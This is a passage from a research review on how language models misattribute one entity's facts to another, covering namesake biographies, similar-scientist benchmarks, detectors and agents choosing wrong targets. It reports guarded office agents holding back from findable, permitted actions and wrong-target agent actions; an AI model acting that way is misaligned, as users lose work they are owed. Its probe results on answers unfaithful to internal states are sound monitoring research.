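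The second answer gives Kawabata's prize to Mishima, but any wrong name would have given the prize to someone else, because the question already specifies it. Questions that ask for an entity therefore make every error look like a misplaced attribute. A study of borrowing should use questions that name the entity and ask for the attribute, as Feng did.

### People with the same name

The clearest examples of models attributing one person's facts to another come from biographies. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five retrieved passages about a name and asked for a biography. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to one Dick Hanley, a swimmer, and the death year to another, an American football coach.

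A standard way to score a biography is to split it into single claims and count those that Wikipedia supports. Every claim about Dick Hanley passes this test. Chiang and Lee therefore added a stricter score, which requires all claims that seem to be about one person to be true of the same person. Human annotators rated 100 biographies from each of three models. The last column below is the drop from the first score to the second, divided by the share of claims that fail the stricter test.

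| Model | Claims true of someone with the name | Claims true of the right person | Share of failures that fit a namesake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | about 78% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | about 76% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | about 52% |

Roughly half to three quarters of the false claims were borrowed from a namesake. This rate is very high, but Chiang and Lee chose the names to produce such errors, and the passages supplied facts about an average of 2.2 people with the same name. The models are also old. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since a guess would rarely match a namesake's exact date of death.

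These facts were given in context, and the error may come before binding. A model that treats all the passages as describing one Dick Hanley can attach every fact to that person and still write a false biography. Passage titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" often gave the models enough information to tell the people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies, while Llama-13b-chat almost always wrote a single one.

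Similar names can also mislead a model about stored facts. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated slightly altered names of public figures as the real person's name 66% of the time, but treated only 3% to 5% of the control names as familiar. If it then gave the famous person's age or country, that answer would be borrowed. But it is often sensible to treat an almost correct name as a misspelling, and doing so is an interpretation of whom the user means rather than misbinding. To detect misbinding, researchers need pairs of real people the model can tell apart.

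### Similar scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues published such a test in July 2026, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The ScientistQA part of their benchmark, TrapQA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. To find these pairs, they removed the names from Wikipedia-linked profiles of 9,090 scientists and converted each profile into a vector. After adjusting for profiles with little information, they kept the 0.01% of pairs with the most similar profiles.

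For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model being tested has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. In separate conversations, the researchers ask whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did, to test whether the model can correctly state the facts needed for the choice.

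| Model and amount of thinking | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both checks were right | Share of wrong choices with both checks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
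| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |

Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the others because Gemini helped to write the questions. Every model, though, answered both checks correctly for a substantial share of the questions on which it made the wrong choice. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, there were no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two supplied profiles, but had difficulty retrieving stored facts and applying them to the choice.

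The checks may overstate what the models know, because each is a single yes-or-no question. A model that knew one fact and guessed the other would be as likely to get both checks right as only one. GPT-5.2 with low thinking got exactly one check right on 394 questions and made the wrong choice on 134 of those. Lucky guesses could therefore explain up to 134 of the 198 wrong choices it made on questions where it got both checks right. For Gemini with low thinking, they could explain at most 16 of 57 such choices. Guessing therefore doesn't explain all the failures to use known facts, but the shares in the last column are probably too high for several models.

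A general preference for famous names doesn't explain the wrong choices well. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions but in only 45% to 57% of the questions that models got wrong. They favour a narrower kind of overshadowing, in which a strong association between a scientist and an award or institution outweighs the word "never" in the question.

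That would be a failure to apply a negative condition, and a model could make it without mixing up the facts about the two scientists. ScientistQA also can't show how often models borrow attributes, because it offers only two options and all but two of the wrong answers name the other scientist. All the pairs are very similar, and without dissimilar pairs for comparison, we can't tell whether similarity caused the errors. Hu and colleagues say that TrapQA diagnoses one controlled class of failures and doesn't measure how common they are.

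### How to estimate the share

A study could estimate the share by comparing borrowed answers with a guessing rate, much as vision researchers use feature errors to correct conjunction errors. For each target entity, the researchers would first choose a *rival*, the entity whose attribute they expect the model to borrow. They would then ask about the target and collect the wrong answers. Let

- b be the proportion of wrong answers that are true of the rival,
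- c be the proportion that would be true of the rival if the model were making plausible guesses, and
- m be the proportion that the model gives because of some specific connection between the target and the rival.

All the answers in m match the rival. The remaining errors, 1 − m, match it only by chance, at the rate c. So

b = m + (1 − m)c

and therefore

m = (b − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Suppose that 40% of the wrong answers match the rival and that guessing would produce a match 25% of the time. Then m = (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. Half of the matching answers are coincidences, and the other half, 20% of all the errors, need an explanation other than chance. The 40% happens to equal Feng's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 25% is invented, so the result isn't an estimate for any real model.

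The estimate of m is sensitive to c. With the same b, m would be 0.33 if c were 0.10 and about 0.08 if c were 0.35. Estimating m precisely also requires many errors. With 62 errors, as in Feng's data for GPT, sampling error in b alone would give a 95% interval for m of about 0.04 to 0.36. With 1,000 errors, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.24.

We can estimate c from matched control entities. Take the two invented chemists from the worked example of a memory. The target is Ann Moss, born in Lyon, and the rival is Ann Ross, born in Paris. The control is a third chemist, Clara Vane, who resembles Moss in country, period and fame but has a very different name and was born in neither city. If 40% of the wrong answers about Moss's birthplace are "Paris", b is 0.40. If 25% of the wrong answers about Vane's birthplace are "Paris", c is 0.25. Vane has no special connection with Ross, so c estimates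 how often a model answers "Paris" when it guesses where such a chemist was born.

The study would need hundreds of targets, each with several controls. The researchers would also have to choose the rivals before seeing the answers, so the estimate would miss attributes borrowed from any other entity. Grading is less of an obstacle. *Beyond Questions* (2026) replaced the values in 3,065 facts from Wikipedia with values from other entities, and an automatic judge accepted only 2.2% of the altered facts.

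### Why the estimate still includes overshadowing

The controls remove the effect of Ross's fame only to the extent that it also affects answers about Vane. In the worked memory, Ross's birthplace displaced Moss's because it was common in the training text and the two names overlapped. Vane's name overlaps with neither, so this error would occur for Moss but not for Vane, and m would include it. The estimate m therefore combines misbinding with any overshadowing that depends on similarity.

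A model may also have learned the false fact from a text that confused the two people. Researchers can check this for models whose training text is public. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a model that put Jennifer Coolidge in the cast of the film *Grown Ups* when the right answer was Maria Bello. The indexed text never mentioned Coolidge together with the film, so the model probably didn't copy the error, but it could have either guessed or confused the two actors.

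### A study that could isolate misbinding

The first addition would be a test of whether the model can recall both facts. Researchers could ask for Moss's and Ross's birthplaces, each in a separate conversation, with several wordings and no list of options. This is a stronger test than the yes-or-no checks in ScientistQA, because a model will rarely produce the correct birthplace several times by chance. Researchers would then test the model in a harder setting and count only errors about facts it had given correctly in the separate conversations.

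It is difficult to vary one thing at a time with real people, because colleagues with similar names may also share a country, and the more famous one appears in more texts. Researchers could instead continue a model's training on biographies of invented people, as *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) does to study conflicting facts about one person. If they assigned 20 birthplaces at random, a uniform guess among the 19 wrong ones would match a given rival's only about 5% of the time. They could also vary how often each biography appears independently of how similar the names are, which would let them distinguish misbinding from overshadowing.

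Tests of load need more care, because when a model lists ten birthplaces in one answer, its earlier statements become part of its input. Once it has written that Ross was born in Paris, Paris is an in-context fact, and a later mistake about Moss may come from that sentence. The researchers would have to separately analyse the errors that occur before the model has written the rival's attribute. They would also need a new value of c for each list length, because a longer list of places offers more material for guesses.

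Last, they would have to change the link and see whether the answer changes with it. Feng and Steinhardt already did this for facts in the prompt by exchanging tags. To do the same for stored facts, researchers could start with a run in which the model wrongly says that Moss was born in Paris. They would replace the activations at the end of Moss's name with those from a run in which the model answers correctly, and check whether this restores "Lyon". The copied activations must come from a layer before the birthplace itself is readable, or they might supply the answer themselves. As a control, the researchers would repeat the test with activations from a third chemist's name.

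The reverse experiment would be just as informative. If researchers insert the part of the activations that distinguishes Ross from Moss into a correct run, the model should answer "Paris" about Moss and still give Ross's birthplace correctly. These interventions require access to the model's activations and may have to cover several layers at once, since a stored fact doesn't seem to have a single location. For closed models, outside researchers could still estimate m and test the effects of similarity and load, but they couldn't confirm that a faulty link caused the errors.

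## What does misbinding mean for detecting false statements?

A false statement that gives one entity another's attribute can pass checks that would catch an invented detail. Suppose a model says that the chemist Ann Moss was born in Paris, when she was born in Lyon and her colleague Ann Ross was born in Paris. The chemist and the city are both real, and Paris is a plausible birthplace, so anyone who checked each part separately would find nothing wrong. The model's confidence may also be high, since it learned Ross's birthplace well.

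Automatic detectors could still catch the error. They can measure the model's uncertainty, compare several answers to the same question, check whether the model recognises the name, or read its activations with a probe. Researchers usually score a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. The score is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

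Nobody has tested these detectors on errors about stored facts that are known to be misbindings. The available tests use broader classes of error that probably include some misbindings.

### Errors that depend on the name

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two open models 12,293 factual questions. For each answer, they stopped the model from attending to the name of the person or thing in the question and measured how much its probabilities for the next word changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* if it wasn't. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is an example of an associated error, because Obama has strong links with Chicago. An example of an unassociated error is saying that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, which is probably a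 guess that depends little on her name.

The table gives the AUROC of four signals for Llama-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the entity's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the entity | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Confidence and familiarity did not help detect associated errors. The probes did a little better, but Cheang and colleagues conclude that they mainly detect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. The known-entity signals described earlier have a similar limit, since a model can recognise Moss and still give Ross's birthplace. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular entities but 1% about the least popular.

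Training the model to decline had the same weakness. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined to answer 82% of new questions of that kind, but after training on associated errors, it declined to answer only 33% of new questions of that kind.

A misbinding between similar names should depend on the name, so it would probably count as an associated error. But associated errors also include ones like the Obama error, which confuses two facts about the same person. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because a confident answer has more probability to lose when the name is hidden, so the test probably classes confident errors as associated more often. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so most were of the kind that is easier to detect.

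### Errors that repeat

Detectors based on repeated sampling put the same question to a model several times. One of them, *semantic entropy*, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that had the same meaning in all 15 samples. When Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions, semantic entropy scored 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.52 on errors that repeated.

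That drop follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors with no variation to measure. Other detectors also got worse, which is more informative. The score for a detector based on the answer's probability fell from 0.85 to 0.62, and the score for a probe fell from 0.93 to 0.79. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) addresses the circularity by using a signal from a single run, and it also finds that repeated errors are harder to detect. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors "stubborn" and warns that sampling can make them look like reliable facts.

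A misbinding should repeat more consistently when the wrong attribute wins by a wider margin. In the example of the two chemists, the wrong city, Paris, scored 1.8 and Lyon scored 1 when the names overlapped by 0.6, so the error should recur in every sample. With the same weights and an overlap of 0.35, the scores are 1.05 and 1, so the answer should vary between samples. Comparing repeated samples would therefore detect misbindings when the scores are close, but miss them when the wrong attribute wins clearly.

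A second model can help detect errors that a model makes repeatedly. When Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers to another and combined probes on both, which raised the score on Llama 3.1 8B's repeated trivia errors from 0.79 to 0.85. This should work for misbindings if they come from accidents of one model's training, but less well if both models learned from text that favours the same famous wrong answer.

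### Choosing between two familiar people

The closest test of the claim about familiar parts uses ScientistQA, the questions described earlier that make a model choose between two similar scientists. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on the questions for which Llama 3.1 8B had separately gotten the relevant facts right.

| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 |
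| SelfCheckGPT, another method based on sampling | 0.59 |
| Best method based on internal activations | 0.73 |
| Written evidence, one-sided check | 0.72 |
| Removing keywords from the question | 0.91 |
| Written evidence, comparing both scientists | 0.93 |

Sampling was again close to useless. The two checks against written evidence could both use the scientists' profiles, and comparing the candidates made a large difference. Only one fact in each description rules out the wrong scientist, so that scientist's profile supports most of the description. A checker that looks only for support will therefore find plenty of it even when the answer is wrong.

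The keyword method needs no outside evidence. In one example, the model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The method first neutralises each keyword in turn and measures how the model's preference between the two names changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the measurements on the rest. If "Warner Bros." was misleading the model, removing it should give the All-Stars clue more influence and shift the preference to Stewart. After a correct answer, removing the decisive clue should just leave the model without a clear preference. A classifier learns to tell these patterns apart.

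A classifier trained only on questions about scientists scored 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. But the method takes a lot of compute because it runs the model many times per question. It also requires access to the model's internals and, in its main form, a rival answer for comparison.

Tong and colleagues attribute the errors to bindings between people and keywords, but their evidence also fits overshadowing. When they trained models further on invented people and repeated one person's fact more often, the models' choices shifted towards that person. The detector can flag such errors, but flagging them doesn't show which explanation is right.

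### Reading out who has which attribute

The probes discussed so far estimate whether an answer is right. Another approach is to read from the activations which attribute the model has linked to which entity, and compare that with the model's output. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) was an early attempt at this for facts given in the prompt. Its *propositional probes* turn activations into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

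They used Tulu-2-13B and prompts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method has three steps:

1. Separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods examine every token. Each reports a value, such as "Laos", or nothing.
2. A similarity measure compares the activations at each attribute with those at each name.
3. The method assigns each attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

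The similarity measure has to respond to binding and ignore content, and finding it was the hard part. The researchers started from the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt had discovered. They moved the tags of both pairs to the midpoint between them, so that the model could no longer tell which country went with which person and had to guess. Then they considered small changes *x* to the activations at a name and *y* to those at a country. If F(*x*, *y*) is the model's average probability of answering correctly, the matrix

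H = ∂²F / ∂*x* ∂*y*

shows which pairs of changes restore the binding when made together. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the *binding subspace*. The similarity of two activations z₁ and z₂ is then

d(z₁, z₂) = z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z₂

where U contains the 50 directions and S their strengths. To check that these directions carry the binding, Feng and colleagues exchanged them between two people's names, and the model then gave each person the other's country. This also worked with three people, although they had found the directions using only two.

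On simple template sentences, the probes recovered all six facts about the two people in 97% of prompts. This fell to 55% when a language model had rewritten the sentences as short stories, and to 26% for Spanish translations of the stories. Asking the model directly recovered all six facts in 100%, 93% and 40% of prompts, respectively. These scores give no credit for partly correct answers. The average overlap between the probes' facts and the true ones was higher, at 90% for the stories and 78% for the Spanish versions.

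Recognising the names and attributes is not enough to recover which attribute belongs to which person. When a random subspace replaced the binding subspace, the probes for names and attributes were as accurate as before, but the method never got all six facts right. Its output had a 33% overlap with the true facts, the same as if it had given three of the six attributes to the wrong person.

The probes are most useful when the model's answers are unfaithful to the prompt. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", direct questions recovered all six facts in 7% of the template prompts, while the probes recovered them in 98%. When the model was fine-tuned to answer wrongly in Spanish, its answers matched none of the true facts, but the probes' overlap with them was still 68%.

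In a third test, the prompts stated the gender of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the genders went against the stereotype, though the probes were less biased than the answers. Feng and colleagues infer that the bias partly affects how the model binds gender to occupation. A probe can reveal a conflict between the model's internal representation and its answer, but if the model has bound the attribute to the wrong person, the probe will output the same wrong pair.

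The method is also noisy with more than two people, because the similarity measure doesn't clearly separate the second from the third. A probe that reads only the last token may also miss a binding after an update, even when the binding is available elsewhere. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes? (2026)* reports that when a text moves objects between boxes, the last token in Llama 3.1 70B doesn't consistently contain the full state of the boxes.

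### Comparing the probe with the answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues applied the comparison to errors that models make without any hostile instruction. On the entity-and-task prompts described earlier, the probe sometimes recovered the right task after the model answered wrongly. The pairings were new in every prompt, so the probe couldn't score well by detecting when the model was recalling a stored fact, the problem Cheang and colleagues identified.

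The study tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, three times each. One third of the prompts were used to train the probe, another third to choose which layer it reads, and the rest to test it. On wrong answers, the probe beat chance by an average of 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6.

To turn this into a detector, they gave each answer a score:

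score = probe's confidence × (+1 if the probe agrees with the answer, −1 if it disagrees)

If the probe is 90% confident that the right task is "deliver", the score is 0.9 when the model outputs "deliver" and −0.9 when it outputs anything else. The probe's confidence alone would be 0.9 in both cases, which explains why it was no better at finding errors than the model's own confidence.

The score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's confidence and 0.065 higher than that of repeated sampling. It was only 0.025 higher than that of *predictive entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The 95% interval for that last difference ran from −0.025 to 0.078, so the probe may have added nothing. Predictive entropy requires only the model's output probabilities, without training or access to activations. Many of these in-context errors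 can therefore be detected from the model's ordinary uncertainty, unlike the associated errors about stored facts.

The benefit also varied widely between models. The score gained 0.27 over the model's own confidence for Pythia-1.4B but lost 0.05 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. In six models, the researchers applied a trained probe to prompts with new words, new filler or a different amount of interference, and it kept its advantage in every case. When they combined two of these changes, the probe did worse than the model's confidence in one of the six models.

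In the steering experiment described earlier, Ravulapalli and colleagues used the probe's reading to correct answers that disagreed with it. They changed the residual stream *h* at the end of the question to

h + 0.5 × ‖h‖ × u

where *u* is a direction of length 1 from the average activations for the model's answer to those for the probe's. The prompts for this test had six pairs and 256 tokens of filler that looked like code.

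| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% |
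| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% |

The average gain of 16.8 points comes mainly from three weak models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the method corrected half the errors but made 6% of the right answers wrong. Right answers were eight times as common as errors, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Any correction method for an accurate model faces this problem, because right answers far outnumber errors and even a low rate of false alarms can offset the gains.

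Even when the researchers steered DeepSeek-Coder towards the correct answer instead of the probe's answer, they repaired only 18% of its errors. The probe's mistakes therefore weren't the only obstacle, and activations at that layer don't fully determine the model's answer. In a separate replication with a fixed layer and strength, steering repaired 25% to 59% of the errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four others.

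The prompts were synthetic and every answer was a single token, so the results may not carry over to reports or contracts. The method also requires access to activations, which users of closed models don't have. Ravulapalli and colleagues suggest testing it next on a software agent that reads a name in code and then edits the wrong thing.

### Does rephrasing recover the right answer?

Anyone can rephrase a question, even for a closed model. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use rephrasing to sort errors about stored facts into three classes:

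- A *semantic illusion* is an error that disappears under at least one rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting.
- A *confabulation* is an error that persists under all of them while the model never expresses doubt. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.
- *Expressed uncertainty* means that the model never answers correctly but admits doubt at least once.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a question psychologists ask, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.

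Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions, using up to 30 paraphrases of each, and found that about ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels. They then evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The table shows the results for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty. In each cell, the first figure is based on labels from ordinary instructions, and the second on labels that also took into account an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

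| Class | Share of errors | Missed by the detectors | Corrected after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% / 64% | 36% / 36% | 30% / 30% |
| Confabulation | 36% / 4% | 34% / 50% | 4% / 2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% / 32% | 23% / 31% | 0% / 0.4% |

Inviting the model to decline turned most confabulations into expressions of uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the few that remained. Methods that read internal activations detected confabulations better than methods that looked for signs of doubt in the wording. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%. Results varied greatly between methods, so the averages are rough.

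If a model misbinds a fact it knows, rephrasing the question should sometimes recover the right answer, and the error would count as a semantic illusion. So would most recall failures, many cases of overshadowing and some lucky guesses, because a single right answer is enough. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. The models answered few of the 30 paraphrases correctly (a median of 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama), so some of those right answers could be guesses. A researcher could make the test more specific to misbinding by recording whose attribute the model gives each time. If the answers alternate between Lyon, where Moss was born, and Paris, where Ross was born, that suggests the model is confusing the two chemists, while a different city each time suggests guessing.

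A user also can't determine which of two answers is true by rephrasing the question. If the answers differ, the user has to check them against another source.

### The right tool and the wrong person

When a model acts as an agent, a mix-up can have consequences before anyone reads the answer. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models, including versions of Claude, Amazon Nova and Llama, on 60 office tasks, such as emailing Alex about a launch, rescheduling a meeting or deleting an old document. The models never chose the wrong tool, but under the four ordinary methods they acted on the wrong person, event or document in 24% to 26% of runs.

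These errors were most common in two kinds of task. When the right calendar event depended on timing, the agents chose the wrong one in 90% to 100% of runs. When the request fitted several targets equally well, any action counted as an error, and the agents acted in 92% to 100% of runs. Shared names caused errors in 20% of runs. Near-duplicate records and different versions of a document caused none.

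Most of these failures aren't misbindings in the sense used here. If two colleagues are called Alex and the request doesn't say which one to email, there is no correct link for the model to lose. The ordinary methods also required the agents to act, so they couldn't ask for clarification. But the failures are hard to detect for the same reason misbound statements are. The tool is right, the recipient exists, and the command is valid, so a test that checks each part separately won't catch the error.

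Suresh Babu and Indukuri then added checks before each action. One version lets the agent act only if the best candidate target is a good enough match and clearly better than the second best. Otherwise the agent has to ask or wait. Another version also requires the agent to record its evidence for choosing the target. Both versions eliminated actions on the wrong target.

Both versions of the check also stopped a lot of useful work. The share of runs with a safe and correct outcome fell from about 75% to 40% with the first version and 34% with the second. Neither version ever chose a wrong tool or target, so in the remaining 60% and 66% of runs the agent must have held back even though the right target could be found. The reported rate of unnecessary questions was 0%, but it covered only tasks with a single plausible candidate. A practical check would have to be less cautious, perhaps by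 applying the strictest standard only to actions that are hard to undo, such as sending or deleting.

### Checking the pair

A useful check has to test whether the entity in a statement has the attribute the statement gives it, and it should include the relation between them. "Obama" and "Chicago" appear together in many true sentences, but Chicago is not Obama's birthplace. Searching for a document that mentions both terms is therefore a weak test. A page about Moss and Ross would contain "Moss" and "Paris" even though it gives Moss's birthplace as Lyon.

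When the facts are in the context, a checker can split each claim into an entity, a relation and an attribute, find the sentence that is supposed to support it, and confirm that the sentence links all three. Checking one entity at a time is safer, and restating the relevant pair near the question can prevent some errors. Asking the question in reverse ("Who lives in Oslo?") is a weaker test. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the binding tags, the model answered wrongly in both directions, so two answers can agree and both be false. If the model's output probabilities are available, predictive entropy is a first filter that takes little compute. A probe is worth adding only if it detects errors better than entropy does on the same model and material.

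For stored facts, the checker needs an outside source. It should first establish which person the claim is about, since a biography can combine true facts about two people with the same name. It should then look up the attribute for that person and search for the person whom the claimed attribute fits best. The second search would find Ross, and comparing the two chemists would show that the model had given Moss the wrong birthplace. The results for ScientistQA suggest that comparing candidates is much more reliable than looking for support for only one.

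A user who has no outside source to check an answer against can ask the question in about ten different wordings, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The user can also ask a different model. If the answers disagree, that is a good reason to distrust them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can confidently give the same wrong answer to every wording, and two models can share a mistake.

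When an agent asks a user to confirm an action, it should include details that distinguish the target from the most similar alternative. A user who is asked "Send to Alex Chen on the launch team, not Alex Kumar in customer success?" could notice that the agent has picked the wrong person, whereas "Send to Alex?" leaves them to assume it has picked the right one.
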